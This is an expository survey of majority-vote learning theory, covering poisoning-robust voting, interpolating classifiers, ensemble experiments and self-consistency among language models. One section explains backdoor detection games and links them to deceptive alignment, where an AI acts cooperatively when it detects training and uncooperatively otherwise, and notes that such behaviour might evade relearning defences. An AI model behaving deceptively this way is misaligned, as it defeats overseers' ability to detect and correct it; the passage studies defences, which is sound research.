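For one-way thresholds, where d = 1, one valid rule predicts "pass" whenever the data are consistent with both labels. Among m students, this rule errs only if the new student has the highest grade of all who fail, which happens with probability at most 1/m. For richer classes, finding suitable directions can take exponential time.

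### Ten altered examples in ten thousand

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, an attacker alters 10 of them, and d = 2. With 40 blocks of 250, each clean voter has an expected error of at most 2/251, or 0.8%. The attacker spoils at most a quarter of the voters, so the vote's error is at most 0.8% / (1/2 − 1/4) = 3.2%. Other block sizes give weaker bounds:

| Blocks | Examples per block | Clean voter's error | Spoiled voters | Vote's error |
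|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0.5% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 250 | 0.8% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 400 | 25 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 16.2% |

Large blocks let the attacker spoil too large a share of the voters, while small blocks give each voter too few examples to learn from. Using four blocks for each altered example minimizes this bound, which is then about 16ηd. If there is no attack, splitting the data gives a much worse bound than training a single predictor on all 10,000 clean examples, which has an expected error of at most 0.02%.

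Hanneke and colleagues use about seven blocks per altered example and prove a bound of 42ηd, which is 8.4% here, though they did not try to optimize the constant. They also prove that no learner can do better than order ηd. Suppose H can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and d − 1 of these inputs have probability η/2 each. Each of these d − 1 inputs appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it appears no more than ηn times. The attacker can then rewrite every appearance, and the learner has to guess the input's label.

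This limit does not depend on n, so if the attacker always controls one example in a thousand, ten million examples are no safer than ten thousand. However, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the example, the lower bound of ηd/32 is 0.006%, about 500 times smaller than the upper bound of 16ηd, which is 3.2%. If the attacker controls 1% of the data and d is 10, the upper bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

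The vote also gives each prediction a guarantee against tampering. Because the blocks are disjoint, altering one example can change at most one vote. If 34 of the 40 votes are for "approve" and 6 are for "reject", an attacker has to change 14 votes to force a tie, so altering 13 examples cannot change the answer. This guarantee requires nothing else of the learning method or the data, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

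### When labels are noisy, a random draw beats the vote

In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and colleagues show that a vote over blocks has an error of at most a constant times the lowest error of any hypothesis in H, plus a term of order ηd. They also prove that this constant must be at least 2 for any deterministic learner.

Majority rule on a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose all 10,000 examples have the same input, with labels from a fair coin, and the learner returns the more common label. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 in about 95% of samples. In those samples, an attacker who can alter slightly more than 100 labels can give either label the majority. The learner is wrong half the time without an attacker, and the attacker can make it wrong in 95% of the other cases, so the error rises from 50% to about 98%. Any deterministic learner that responds to data has some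 point where its answer switches from one label to the other, and near that point a small change in the data is enough to switch it.

A learner can take the majority of 101 labels drawn at random from the sample to protect against an attacker who alters labels. If the attacker has altered 1% of the labels, about one of the 101 is altered on average. One altered label makes a right majority wrong only if the vote would otherwise have been 51 to 50, which has a chance of about 8%.

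In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) extended this to general classes and found that the optimal excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithms. Their learner draws a single hypothesis at random instead of taking a vote. For a finite class, it draws h with probability proportional to exp(−s · error of h on the sample), where s controls how strongly the draw favours low error. Altering a share η of the examples changes every hypothesis's sample error by at most η, so the probabilities change little if sη is small. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random part of the sample to pick a finite set of representatives.

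Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner can keep an attacker who knows its random numbers from being as powerful as one who faces a deterministic learner. The learner draws one number r between 0 and 1, computes the probability p that the original random learner would answer 1, and answers 1 if r is at most p. Suppose p is 70% on clean data and the attacker can push it down to 62%. The prediction then changes only if r lies between 62% and 70%, and the chance of this is 8% whether or not the attacker sees r. Seeing r would help if the attacker could then choose a new data distribution, but the distribution is already fixed.

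The proven constants are again large. The upper bound on the excess error is 36√(ηd) · ln(e/(ηd)), which drops below 100% only when ηd is under about four in a million. The lower bound is √(ηd)/36. For any learner, some fixed distribution also keeps the excess error at order √(ηd) for infinitely many sample sizes. An attacker who controls a constant share of the data therefore rules out the fast learning curves that are possible without an attacker.

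### Detecting a backdoor when it is triggered

An attacker may also alter the finished classifier instead of its training data. A backdoor is a change that makes a classifier misbehave on a particular input, the trigger, while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define detection as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution D and an original function f from a class of VC dimension d.
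2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the function and run it on as many random inputs as it likes, but never sees the other function. The defense depends on the trigger being random. Suppose each function in the class gives 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, so the class has VC dimension 1. An attacker who knew x* before choosing f could pick an f that gives 1 at x* and an f* that gives 1 at some other random input. The function f* with x* would then look just like a clean function with a random input, so no defender could do better than guessing.

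The defence adapts the proof for poisoned data by relearning the function from its own outputs. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses the one-inclusion graph predictor to predict the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this r times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's output on the suspicious input, the defender reports a backdoor.

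If the function is clean, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, at least half of them are wrong with probability at most

2d/m

If the function is f*, the defender wants to predict f(x*), and each of its votes can fail for two reasons. The sample may include an input on which f* differs from f, which gives the predictor a false label, or the predictor may get x* wrong even when all its labels come from f. If half of the votes fail, at least one of these reasons applies to at least a quarter of all the votes.

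A sample of m − 1 inputs includes an altered one with probability at most (m − 1)ε. The defender sets m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps this probability at or below 1/5. Once the attacker has chosen f*, the samples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a quarter of them contain a false label to

exp(−2r(1/4 − 1/5)²) = exp(−r/200)

With 2,000 votes this is below 0.005%. Markov's inequality would be useless here, since it gives only (1/5)/(1/4) = 80%.

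For the second reason, the proof has to use Markov's inequality, which gives a bound of 4d/m. The samples are still independent, but all the votes are on the same input x*. The predictor's average error of d/m might come from a small set of hard inputs on which it nearly always fails. If x* is one of them, nearly all the votes will be wrong, however many there are. By contrast, the limit of 1/5 on false labels holds for every trigger.

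Clean and altered functions are equally likely, so the defender's overall chance of losing is the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. This average is 3d/m, which is less than

15dε

For d = 2 and a backdoor that alters one input in 10,000, the defender loses at most 0.3% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no defender can reduce the chance of losing below (d − 1)ε/2, as long as this quantity is less than one half. So reliable detection is possible only if ε, the share of inputs altered, is much smaller than 1/d. If d is a million, the upper bound of 15dε is below 100% only if the backdoor alters fewer than one input in 15 million.

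A single random draw can replace the vote here as well. The defender gives each function h in the class a weight that falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which h differs from the received function, then draws one h to predict the label. If the exponent is of order 1/ε, replacing f with f* changes each function's probability by at most a constant factor. With suitable starting weights, the bound is worse than the vote's only by a logarithm. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real backdoors, since the defender could approximate it by slightly varying the received model's parameters instead of training many new models.

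The one-inclusion predictor takes exponential time, but any efficient learner for the class can replace it if ε is small enough. About 920 votes then suffice for 99% confidence. But for rich enough classes, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient detector exists.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. Their post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the strength of the analogy limits what their results show. The game requires the attacker to make a backdoor work for a random trigger, but nothing forces a deceptive model to misbehave on random inputs. The post also calls defences based on relearning unsatisfying against deceptive alignment. If ordinary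 training produced the deceptive behaviour, training more voters in a similar way could reproduce it in most of them, and the vote would then approve it.

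## Whether most hypotheses that fit the data are good

The good-fraction bound works only if voters with well over half of the weight have low error. The Bayesian vote from earlier keeps only the hypotheses that fit the sample and rescales their prior weights. Whether the bound helps for this vote depends on how much of the rescaled weight, called the fitting weight, is on hypotheses with low error.

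### A target with enough prior weight

Suppose the labels follow a fixed target without noise, and hypotheses that behave exactly like the target have total prior weight p. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that for δ below 1/5,

(ln(1/p) + 6 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples suffice for most of the fitting weight to be good. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples, hypotheses with error ε or more then hold less than δ of it.

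The result holds because bad hypotheses rarely survive. A hypothesis with error ε or more fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). So the bad hypotheses that survive have an average prior weight of at most e^(−εn), and by Markov's inequality their weight exceeds e^(−εn)/δ with probability at most δ. The target always survives, so the total surviving weight is at least p. The bad share is therefore at most

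e^(−εn) / (δp)

This falls to δ at n = (ln(1/p) + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε, slightly fewer examples than the theorem requires. Buzaglo and colleagues derive their number by imagining a learner, called Guess and Check, that draws hypotheses from the prior until one fits the data. The target is usually drawn within a few times 1/p tries, so the learner in effect chooses from a list of about that length, fixed before it sees the data.

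If p = 2^(−100), δ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and 6 ln(20) is 18.0, so about 8,730 examples are enough. With 90% probability, at least 90% of the weight is then on voters with error below 1%, and the good-fraction bound limits the vote's error to 2.25%. The PAC-Bayes theorem gives a slightly tighter bound. Its KL term is at most ln(1/p), and no voter errs on the sample, so it limits the average error to 0.88% and the vote's error to about 1.8%. Halving p adds only 69 examples to the number needed.

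### Why wide networks can favour narrow targets

For a neural network, p depends on how many settings of the weights compute the target. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that all settings are equally likely. They also assume that a narrower network of the same depth, the teacher, computes the labels exactly. A wide network matches the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and ignore the other neurons, whatever values the remaining weights take.

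For example, a network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and one output has 1,023,001 weights and biases. If the teacher's hidden layers have 50 neurons each, only 52,101 of these numbers need particular values. With Q = 4, the number of examples needed for ε = 1% and δ = 0.1 then falls from 142 million to 7.2 million. If every neuron also has an adjustable scale, setting its scale and bias to zero switches it off. Then only 7,552 numbers need particular values, and 1.05 million examples are enough.

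It is not known whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the 30% test error of ResNet18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet data set if the teacher were about an eighth as wide as ResNet18, with 241,000 parameters. They note that they cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because standard training might not find it.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, reach the same count in a different setting, where the outputs are exact real numbers and the network is a smooth function of its weights. Each example is an equation that typically removes one dimension from the set of wrong parameter settings that still fit. Once that set has fewer dimensions than the set of settings equivalent to the target, the wrong set has zero volume, and a network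 chosen at random from those that fit has exactly zero error. For the network above, without the scales, this happens after at most 52,102 examples.

The theorem doesn't apply to classification, because a label only shows which side of a boundary an input is on. In the exam example, adding more students narrows the range of consistent thresholds but never reduces it to a single threshold.

Yoshida and colleagues tested a looser version of the claim, using networks that fit the training data only approximately. For small deep linear networks, they drew weights at random until the training loss was below 0.01. For LeNet, a network for recognising digits, random draws would have taken too long, so they trained 2,000 networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent. Once the number of training examples exceeded the predicted number, test losses were low but not zero. The LeNet result is weaker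 evidence about networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, since Adam may favour some of these networks over others. A gradient-free search gave largely similar results.

### Fitting noisy labels

If some labels are wrong, the target doesn't fit the sample, and every hypothesis that does fit has to reproduce the wrong labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can do this with few extra weights. At a noise rate of 10%, memorizing the flipped labels takes about 0.47 binary weights per example. Each example therefore adds 0.325 to ln(1/p), which grows linearly with the sample size. As a result, the basic argument can't give an error bound below 1 − e^(−0.325), or about 28%, however many examples there are.

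For noise that strikes every input independently at rate r, Harel and colleagues prove that a typical fitting network errs on about

2r(1 − r)

of new noisy labels. That is 18% when r is 10%, while the target errs on 10%. Two independently corrupted copies of the target's labels would differ at the same rate. The factor of two then limits the vote's error only to 36%, though the vote may do much better.

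### Random networks compared with trained ones

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured how accurately typical networks that fit their training data classify new images. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. Because randomly drawn weights would almost never fit hundreds of examples, the researchers used a random walk from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows test errors for their basic network.

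| Data set | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| MNIST | 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 32.7% | 23.6% |

The gap between trained networks and randomly chosen networks that fit the data narrowed with each increase in data for five of the six combinations of network and data set. Pakman and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier studies. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found the random networks worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues used much more data and often found them as good or better.

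The test accuracies of networks that fit the data also clustered more tightly as the amount of data grew. Hypotheses that fit the data can have similar error rates without those rates being low. With 600 MNIST examples, nearly all networks that fit the data have error rates close to 25%, more than twice that of gradient descent.

In some models, typical networks that fit the data learn nothing useful. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random network's matrix become nearly independent, so fitting some measurements reveals almost nothing about the rest. For certain activation functions, the paper proves that random weights that fit the measurements end up no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Greater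 depth helps in linear networks with suitably normalized weights. It makes the computed matrix nearly rank one, the simplest kind, and if the true matrix is too, fitting the measurements approximately recovers it.

This is compatible with the result on narrow teachers, because there the required number of examples grows with the width of the network, whereas Alexander and colleagues fix the number of measurements regardless of width.

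### Are good linear classifiers common or rare?

In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) sampled 10,000 random linear classifiers that fit 350 training images of 784 pixels each. Almost all of the classifiers for telling handwritten zeros from ones had a test error of at most 5%. For telling shirts from trousers, about 60% had an error of at most 5%, and almost all had at most 8%. The average error on the clothing task was therefore at most about 6.2%, so the error of a majority vote is at most twice that, or 12.4%.

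Theisen and colleagues also constructed bad classifiers by adding deliberately misleading training points. These classifiers fit all the original training images but were wrong on nearly every test image. The researchers call good classifiers abundant because typical errors are far below this worst case.

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) set a higher standard by comparing classifiers that fit the data with those found by ordinary learning algorithms. In one of their models, the inputs form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one per label, and the distance between the centres stays fixed as d grows. They prove that if the number of examples is a small enough fraction of d, all but an exponentially small share of the fitting classifiers have almost the same error. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent and a convex optimization method both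 beat this typical error at every sample size tried, so classifiers as good as the ones these methods found are exponentially rare among those that fit.

Suppose there are 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions and the class centres are two standard deviations apart. A classifier that used the right direction would misclassify 16% of inputs. According to Chen and El Alaoui's formulas, a typical classifier that fits the examples misclassifies about 47%, and the best possible use of the data gives an error rate of about 38%.

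The theory of Theisen and colleagues covers easier data. It assumes that any two examples, after multiplying each by its label and scaling it to length one, have the same positive correlation ρ. Typical errors are then close to

(1 − ρ) / (nρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and 350 examples, this is 2.6%. In the Gaussian example above, however, the average correlation is only about 1/3,000, much smaller than the random fluctuations of around 1/55. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the assumption can hold only if the distance between the centres grows with the dimension, and in that case their own formulas also give a low typical error.

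The two papers do not conflict, because they study data of different difficulty and use "good" in different senses. Theisen and colleagues conjectured that classifiers that fit the data tend to share one error rate, and Chen and El Alaoui proved this in their setting. It is easy to read too much into the 2020 title, because a classifier can be far better than the worst case and still far worse than a trained one.

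### A useful vote without good voters

When the labels have no noise and there are many examples, most classifiers that fit the data can be accurate and similar to each other. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives error rates for linear classifiers with α examples per dimension. For large α, a classifier picked at random from those that fit the data has an error of about 0.625/α, and a vote over many of them has an error of about 0.442/α. At 100 examples per dimension, these are 0.63% and 0.44%.

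Voting can help even more when the typical voter is poor. In the case with 300 noisy examples, each classifier that fits the data is a direction in 3,000-dimensional space, and the overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Chen and El Alaoui's formulas give a typical voter an overlap of about 0.073 with the true direction, and two typical voters an overlap of about 0.062 with each other.

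Averaging many voters cancels most of what is peculiar to each. The average direction has length √0.062 ≈ 0.25, so its overlap with the true direction, after rescaling to length one, is 0.073/0.25 ≈ 0.3. If the voters' outputs on a new input are spread evenly around their mean, the vote follows this average direction and errs on about 38% of inputs. This is close to the best possible, although a typical voter errs on 47%. The factor-of-two bound limits the vote's error only to 94%, and the good-fraction bound doesn't help because hardly any voter is good.

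## Experiments with forests and neural networks

In the 2023 paper that introduced competent votes, Theisen and colleagues also measured how much voting improves ordinary trained models. They used five kinds of vote:

| Voters | Number of voters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees in a random forest | 20 or 100 | Handwritten digits (5,000 MNIST images), toxic chemicals (QSAR), thyroid disease |
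| Bagged random-feature classifiers | 30 or 100 | The same three |
| ResNet18 image networks, trained separately | 5 | Small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10) |
| BERT language models, trained separately | 25 | Seven text tasks from the GLUE benchmark |
| Networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior | 100 | CIFAR-10, film reviews (IMDB) |

A random-feature classifier passes the input through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only a linear classifier on top. ResNet18 and BERT are small and old by the standards of 2026.

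To test competence, Theisen and colleagues ran the voters on held-out examples, recorded the share of voters that were wrong on each example as an estimate of W(x), and checked the definition at every t. For five equally weighted voters, this takes three comparisons. Examples with exactly two wrong voters must be at least as common as examples with three, examples with one or two wrong voters must be at least as common as examples with three or four, and the correct label must have a majority at least half of the time.

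The votes that Theisen and colleagues tested were competent, except for the BERT votes on two of the seven text tasks, which narrowly failed. They suggest that this may be noise from small test sets. If only 20 test examples have a narrow majority, and narrow majorities are right half of the time on average, more than half of the 20 will be wrong in 41% of samples.

### Improvement follows disagreement

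Theisen and colleagues express the benefit of voting as a share of the average error:

improvement = (average error − L(MV)) / average error

A vote that never errs has an improvement of 100%, and one that errs twice as often as its members do on average has an improvement of −100%. For competent votes with two labels, the theory puts the improvement between r − 1 and r, where r is the members' disagreement divided by their average error.

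The experiments varied the size of the models in eight combinations of model and data set. In six of these, the correlation between improvement and r was at least 0.96. In the other two, both on the thyroid data, it was about 0.8. The slope differed between forests and random-feature classifiers even on the same data, which the theory doesn't explain.

Masegosa and colleagues' 2020 results show the same relation in forests of 100 trees. They measured the trees' errors and disagreement on examples left out of training, and the forest's error on separate test data. The table shows eight of their 17 data sets.

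| Data set | Average error of trees | Disagreement / average error | Vote's error | Vote's error / average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.9% | 0.84 | 16.9% | 0.81 |
| SVMguide1 | 4.6% | 1.00 | 3.1% | 0.68 |
| Phishing | 5.1% | 1.13 | 2.9% | 0.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.5% | 1.21 | 11.8% | 0.50 |
| Splice | 17.6% | 1.43 | 3.0% | 0.17 |
| MNIST | 18.7% | 1.47 | 3.1% | 0.17 |
| Pendigits | 6.4% | 1.56 | 0.9% | 0.13 |
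| Sensorless | 2.2% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

Over all 17 data sets, the correlation between improvement and r is again about 0.96. The vote's error ranges from 0 to 0.81 times the average error, with a median of 0.48. Every forest therefore did better than its trees did on average, and none came near the worst case, in which the vote's error is twice the average error.

The trees are also far from independent. A majority vote of a hundred independent voters with the Adult trees' error rate would be wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but the actual forest is wrong on one in six. When one Adult tree is wrong, a second is also wrong 58% of the time, compared with 21% if their mistakes were independent. Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, had already pointed out that trees that are accurate on their own make highly correlated predictions,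 so voting corrects fewer of their errors.

In a further experiment, Masegosa and colleagues halved the number of examples drawn for each tree. This made the trees less accurate but more varied, and the error of the vote hardly changed. On Phishing, the average error of the trees rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, while the error of the vote rose from 2.9% to 3.0%.

Disagreement helps only on inputs that the vote gets right, as *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) also points out. The strong correlations above suggest that most of the disagreement in these forests was on such inputs.

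### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Voting helped much less when the voters made no mistakes on their training data. As Theisen and colleagues added features to the bagged random-feature classifiers, disagreement relative to error and the improvement from voting both rose until the classifiers had just enough features to fit their training data perfectly. With more features, both fell, and the classifiers eventually disagreed less often than they erred.

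The ResNet18 networks behaved similarly when their width and the number of examples per training step varied. Whenever the networks in a ResNet18 vote disagreed less often than they erred, they fit the training data perfectly. On all seven tasks, the fine-tuned BERT models, which are very large for their small data sets, also disagreed less often than they erred, and voting helped them little.

The Bayesian samples did not fit their training data perfectly, because the sampling method also draws networks that fit less well than the best one. The sampled networks disagreed with each other more often than they made errors, and their votes were substantially more accurate than single networks.

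Allowing more leaves per tree in a forest raised the improvement until the trees fit their training data perfectly, after which it stayed constant instead of falling as it did for the other ensembles. A tree stops growing when each of its leaves contains examples of only one label, so raising the limit on leaves further has no effect. A neural network can keep getting wider after it reaches zero training error.

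A small improvement from voting isn't necessarily a bad result, since Theisen and colleagues cite earlier work in which one large network was as accurate as a vote over several smaller ones. Training two copies of a large network may be enough to tell whether more copies would help. If the two rarely disagree compared with how often they err, a larger vote will not help much.

### Predicting a large vote from three voters

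Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, tried to predict the error of a large vote. They define the polarization of a vote as

η = P[W(x) > 1/2] / E[W(x)²]

The denominator is the joint error. If there are no ties, the vote can be wrong only where W(x) is above one half, so

L(MV) ≤ η · joint error

With two labels this is an equality, so the bound is useful only if the polarization η can be predicted. Markov's inequality limits η to at most 4, and competence lowers that limit to 2. The value of η is 1 for identical voters, 0.7 for three independent voters with 10% error rates, and 2.25 for Bax's three voters.

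Kim and colleagues avoid exact ties, which competence forbids, by adding a tiny random amount to each voter's weight.

They also prove an upper bound on the polarization η that can be computed from a test sample. As the sample grows, this bound approaches the larger of 4/3 and the polarization measured on the sample. The value 4/3 is where two cases in the proof meet, so the theorem gives no reason to expect real networks to have a polarization near 4/3.

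Kim and colleagues trained five networks for each of many combinations of architecture, width and batch size. Among votes of networks that fit their training data perfectly, all but one had a polarization below 4/3. They conjecture that this holds for such networks in general, but the exception means that it can hold only for most of them. The polarization of a forest can exceed 4/3. In the two-label results of Masegosa and colleagues, the vote's error divided by the joint error is 0 for Mushroom, 0.6 for Splice and 1.4 for Adult.

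If we accept 4/3, three networks are enough for a prediction. Let a be their average error and J the share of inputs on which two different networks are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs. Two random draws from N voters pick the same voter with probability 1/N, so the joint error of N voters should be about a/N + (1 − 1/N)J. Kim and colleagues write their formula in terms of disagreement, but it simplifies to

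predicted error = (4/3) · (a/N + (1 − 1/N) · J)

Suppose that three networks each err on 10% of images and that each pair errs together on 6%. The formula predicts an error of 9.8% for a vote of three networks, 8.5% for ten and 8% for a very large number. Most of the possible reduction in error would come from the first ten networks. A second version of the formula replaces 4/3 with the polarization of the three networks.

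Kim and colleagues compared both versions with actual votes of up to 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 10 networks on three other image data sets. They call the predictions "very close" and show this in graphs, but don't say how large the errors were. The C-bound and the competence bound with disagreement were well above the average error of a single network, so they were useless for this purpose.

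The formula can't hold for every N. A single voter always has a polarization of 1, so for N = 1 the prediction is a third too high. The formula can also fail when there are many voters. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs voters that all have an average error of 25%, but voting affects their error very differently. In the table, voters err independently on any given input, and the last column applies the formula with a polarization of 4/3.

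| Where the voters err | Three voters | Very many voters | Predicted for very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time on a third of inputs | 28.1% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 49% of the time on 51% of inputs | 24.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| 80% of the time on 21% of inputs and 40% of the time on another 21% | 26.0% | 20.8% | 22.2% |

In the last case, the error rises to 26.2% with five voters and doesn't fall below the original 25% until there are 17. Someone who tried three voters and then five would probably conclude that voting was harmful. In the second case, the error with three voters gives almost no sign that a large enough vote would never err. These cases are artificial. The formula has worked well on image networks, which suggests that trained networks seldom resemble the first two cases, but results from three voters can't show whether a new task resembles them.

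### Subgroups and changed conditions

All these experiments used ordinary data sets and training methods, so they don't rule out arrangements in which the wrong voters form the smallest possible majority, with different voters wrong on different examples. Ordinary training doesn't search for such arrangements, but no theorem guarantees that it avoids them.

The result also depends on which inputs we count. For example, five networks may have a competent vote over all the images. If we keep only the images on which exactly three of them give the same wrong label and the other two are right, the average error is 60%, the vote's error is 100% and the polarization is 2.8.

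Moderate changes in the data did not have this effect on the ResNet18 votes. Theisen and colleagues found them competent on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photos for the same ten classes, and on several sets of deliberately corrupted images.

Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, trained votes of 21 classifiers to detect diseases such as skin cancer in medical images, and tested competence separately on the sick patients in each demographic group. On two data sets, the vote was not competent for any group when the required detection rate for the group's sick patients was set below 50%. Voting can then make detection worse. If 21 independent classifiers each detect 40% of cases, their majority detects only 17%. The vote can still have high overall accuracy if most patients are healthy and the classifiers rarely raise false alarms.

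When Rystrøm and colleagues required a detection rate of at least 70% on validation data, the votes were competent on the test data too. Below 70%, the results were mixed. The margin above 50% is necessary because some groups have few sick patients. By their formula, with 30 sick patients in each of the validation and test sets, a classifier needs a validation rate of about 71% for 95% confidence that its test rate will be above 50%.

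Competence can also fail when a machine runs under new conditions. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested a system that combined three classifiers to diagnose bearing faults under an operating condition missing from the training data. The system's decision was wrong in 28.7% of the cases where all three classifiers supported it. Exactly two supported it in more than half of the 5,859 test cases, and in those it was wrong 72.9% of the time. The paper doesn't test competence, but its counts imply that at least two of the three classifiers were right in at most 46% of cases, and competence requires at least 50%.

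## Votes among language models

People take votes among language models in two ways. One, called self-consistency, is to ask a single model the same question many times and keep its most frequent answer. The other is to ask several models and keep the most common answer.

In self-consistency, a voter is one possible run of the model. A language model picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same question can lead to different answers. The weight of a run is its probability, and W(x) is the chance that a single answer to question x is wrong. The average error is therefore the error rate of a single answer, and the factor-two bound means that the vote's error rate is at most twice that.

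In a poll, each model is a voter, usually with equal weight, and W(x) is the share of models that are wrong on x. The bound limits the vote's error relative to the average model's error, so the vote can still be worse than the best model. If one model is perfect and two others make identical mistakes on 15% of questions, the average error is 10% and the vote's error is 15%, which is within the bound but worse than the perfect model's error.

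### Many answers from one model

A language model's sampled answers to a fixed question are independent draws, so a large vote almost always returns the model's most frequent answer. If a single answer is right with probability p, voting raises the chance of success from p to nearly 1 when the right answer is the most frequent one, and lowers it to nearly 0 when some wrong answer is more frequent.

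On a question with four options, the right answer can win the vote with barely more than 25% of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 percentage points over a single sample. If the right answer loses, it has at most half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the gains and losses from voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. The vote was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the typical gain was larger than the typical loss. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and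 the largest gain was about 70.

These are weak models, and Llama did little better than guessing. Voting helps much more when a model is usually right. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, a large enough vote is almost certain to get them all right. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency in 2023, reported substantial gains on easier problems.

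Trusting the vote only when most samples agreed worked badly on GPQA. On 59 questions, at least three-quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, but the agreed answer was right on only 31 of them. For Llama, it was right on 10 of 35. Markov's inequality allows many such failures when single answers are usually wrong. With Qwen's average error of 65.8%, it guarantees only that no more than 88% of questions have at least 75% of the vote's weight on wrong answers.

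Weighting the samples by the model's confidence looks no more promising. Even when one of Qwen's answers differed from the most frequent answer to the same question, the model typically assigned the letter it chose a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option. Right answers had slightly higher confidence than wrong ones across different questions, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among answers to the same question, which are the ones a vote has to choose between.

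Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites results for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, the answer stayed the same in at least 80% of rewordings of the question.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied how strongly samples agree when the vote is wrong. It used public data from three models of the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 sampled answers per vote, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition that is not multiple-choice. Its figures imply that when GPT-4.1's vote on GPQA was wrong, on average 87% of the samples gave the same wrong answer. By the exact relation between a vote and its members, the vote's error is then at most 1/0.87 = 1.15 times the average error, and the actual ratio was 0.99.

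They then tested whether the agreement arises because each question has certain tempting wrong answers, which the samples hit independently. Simulations based on this assumption reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, which Zhang and colleagues sampled with one fixed prompt, the simulations reproduced practically all of it, as expected, because samples from the same model and prompt are independent once the question is fixed. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the tempting answer could change from one vote to the next. This may explain why the simulations reproduced less of the agreement in that data.

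### Polling different models

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some of the extra agreement would appear even if the models erred independently, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

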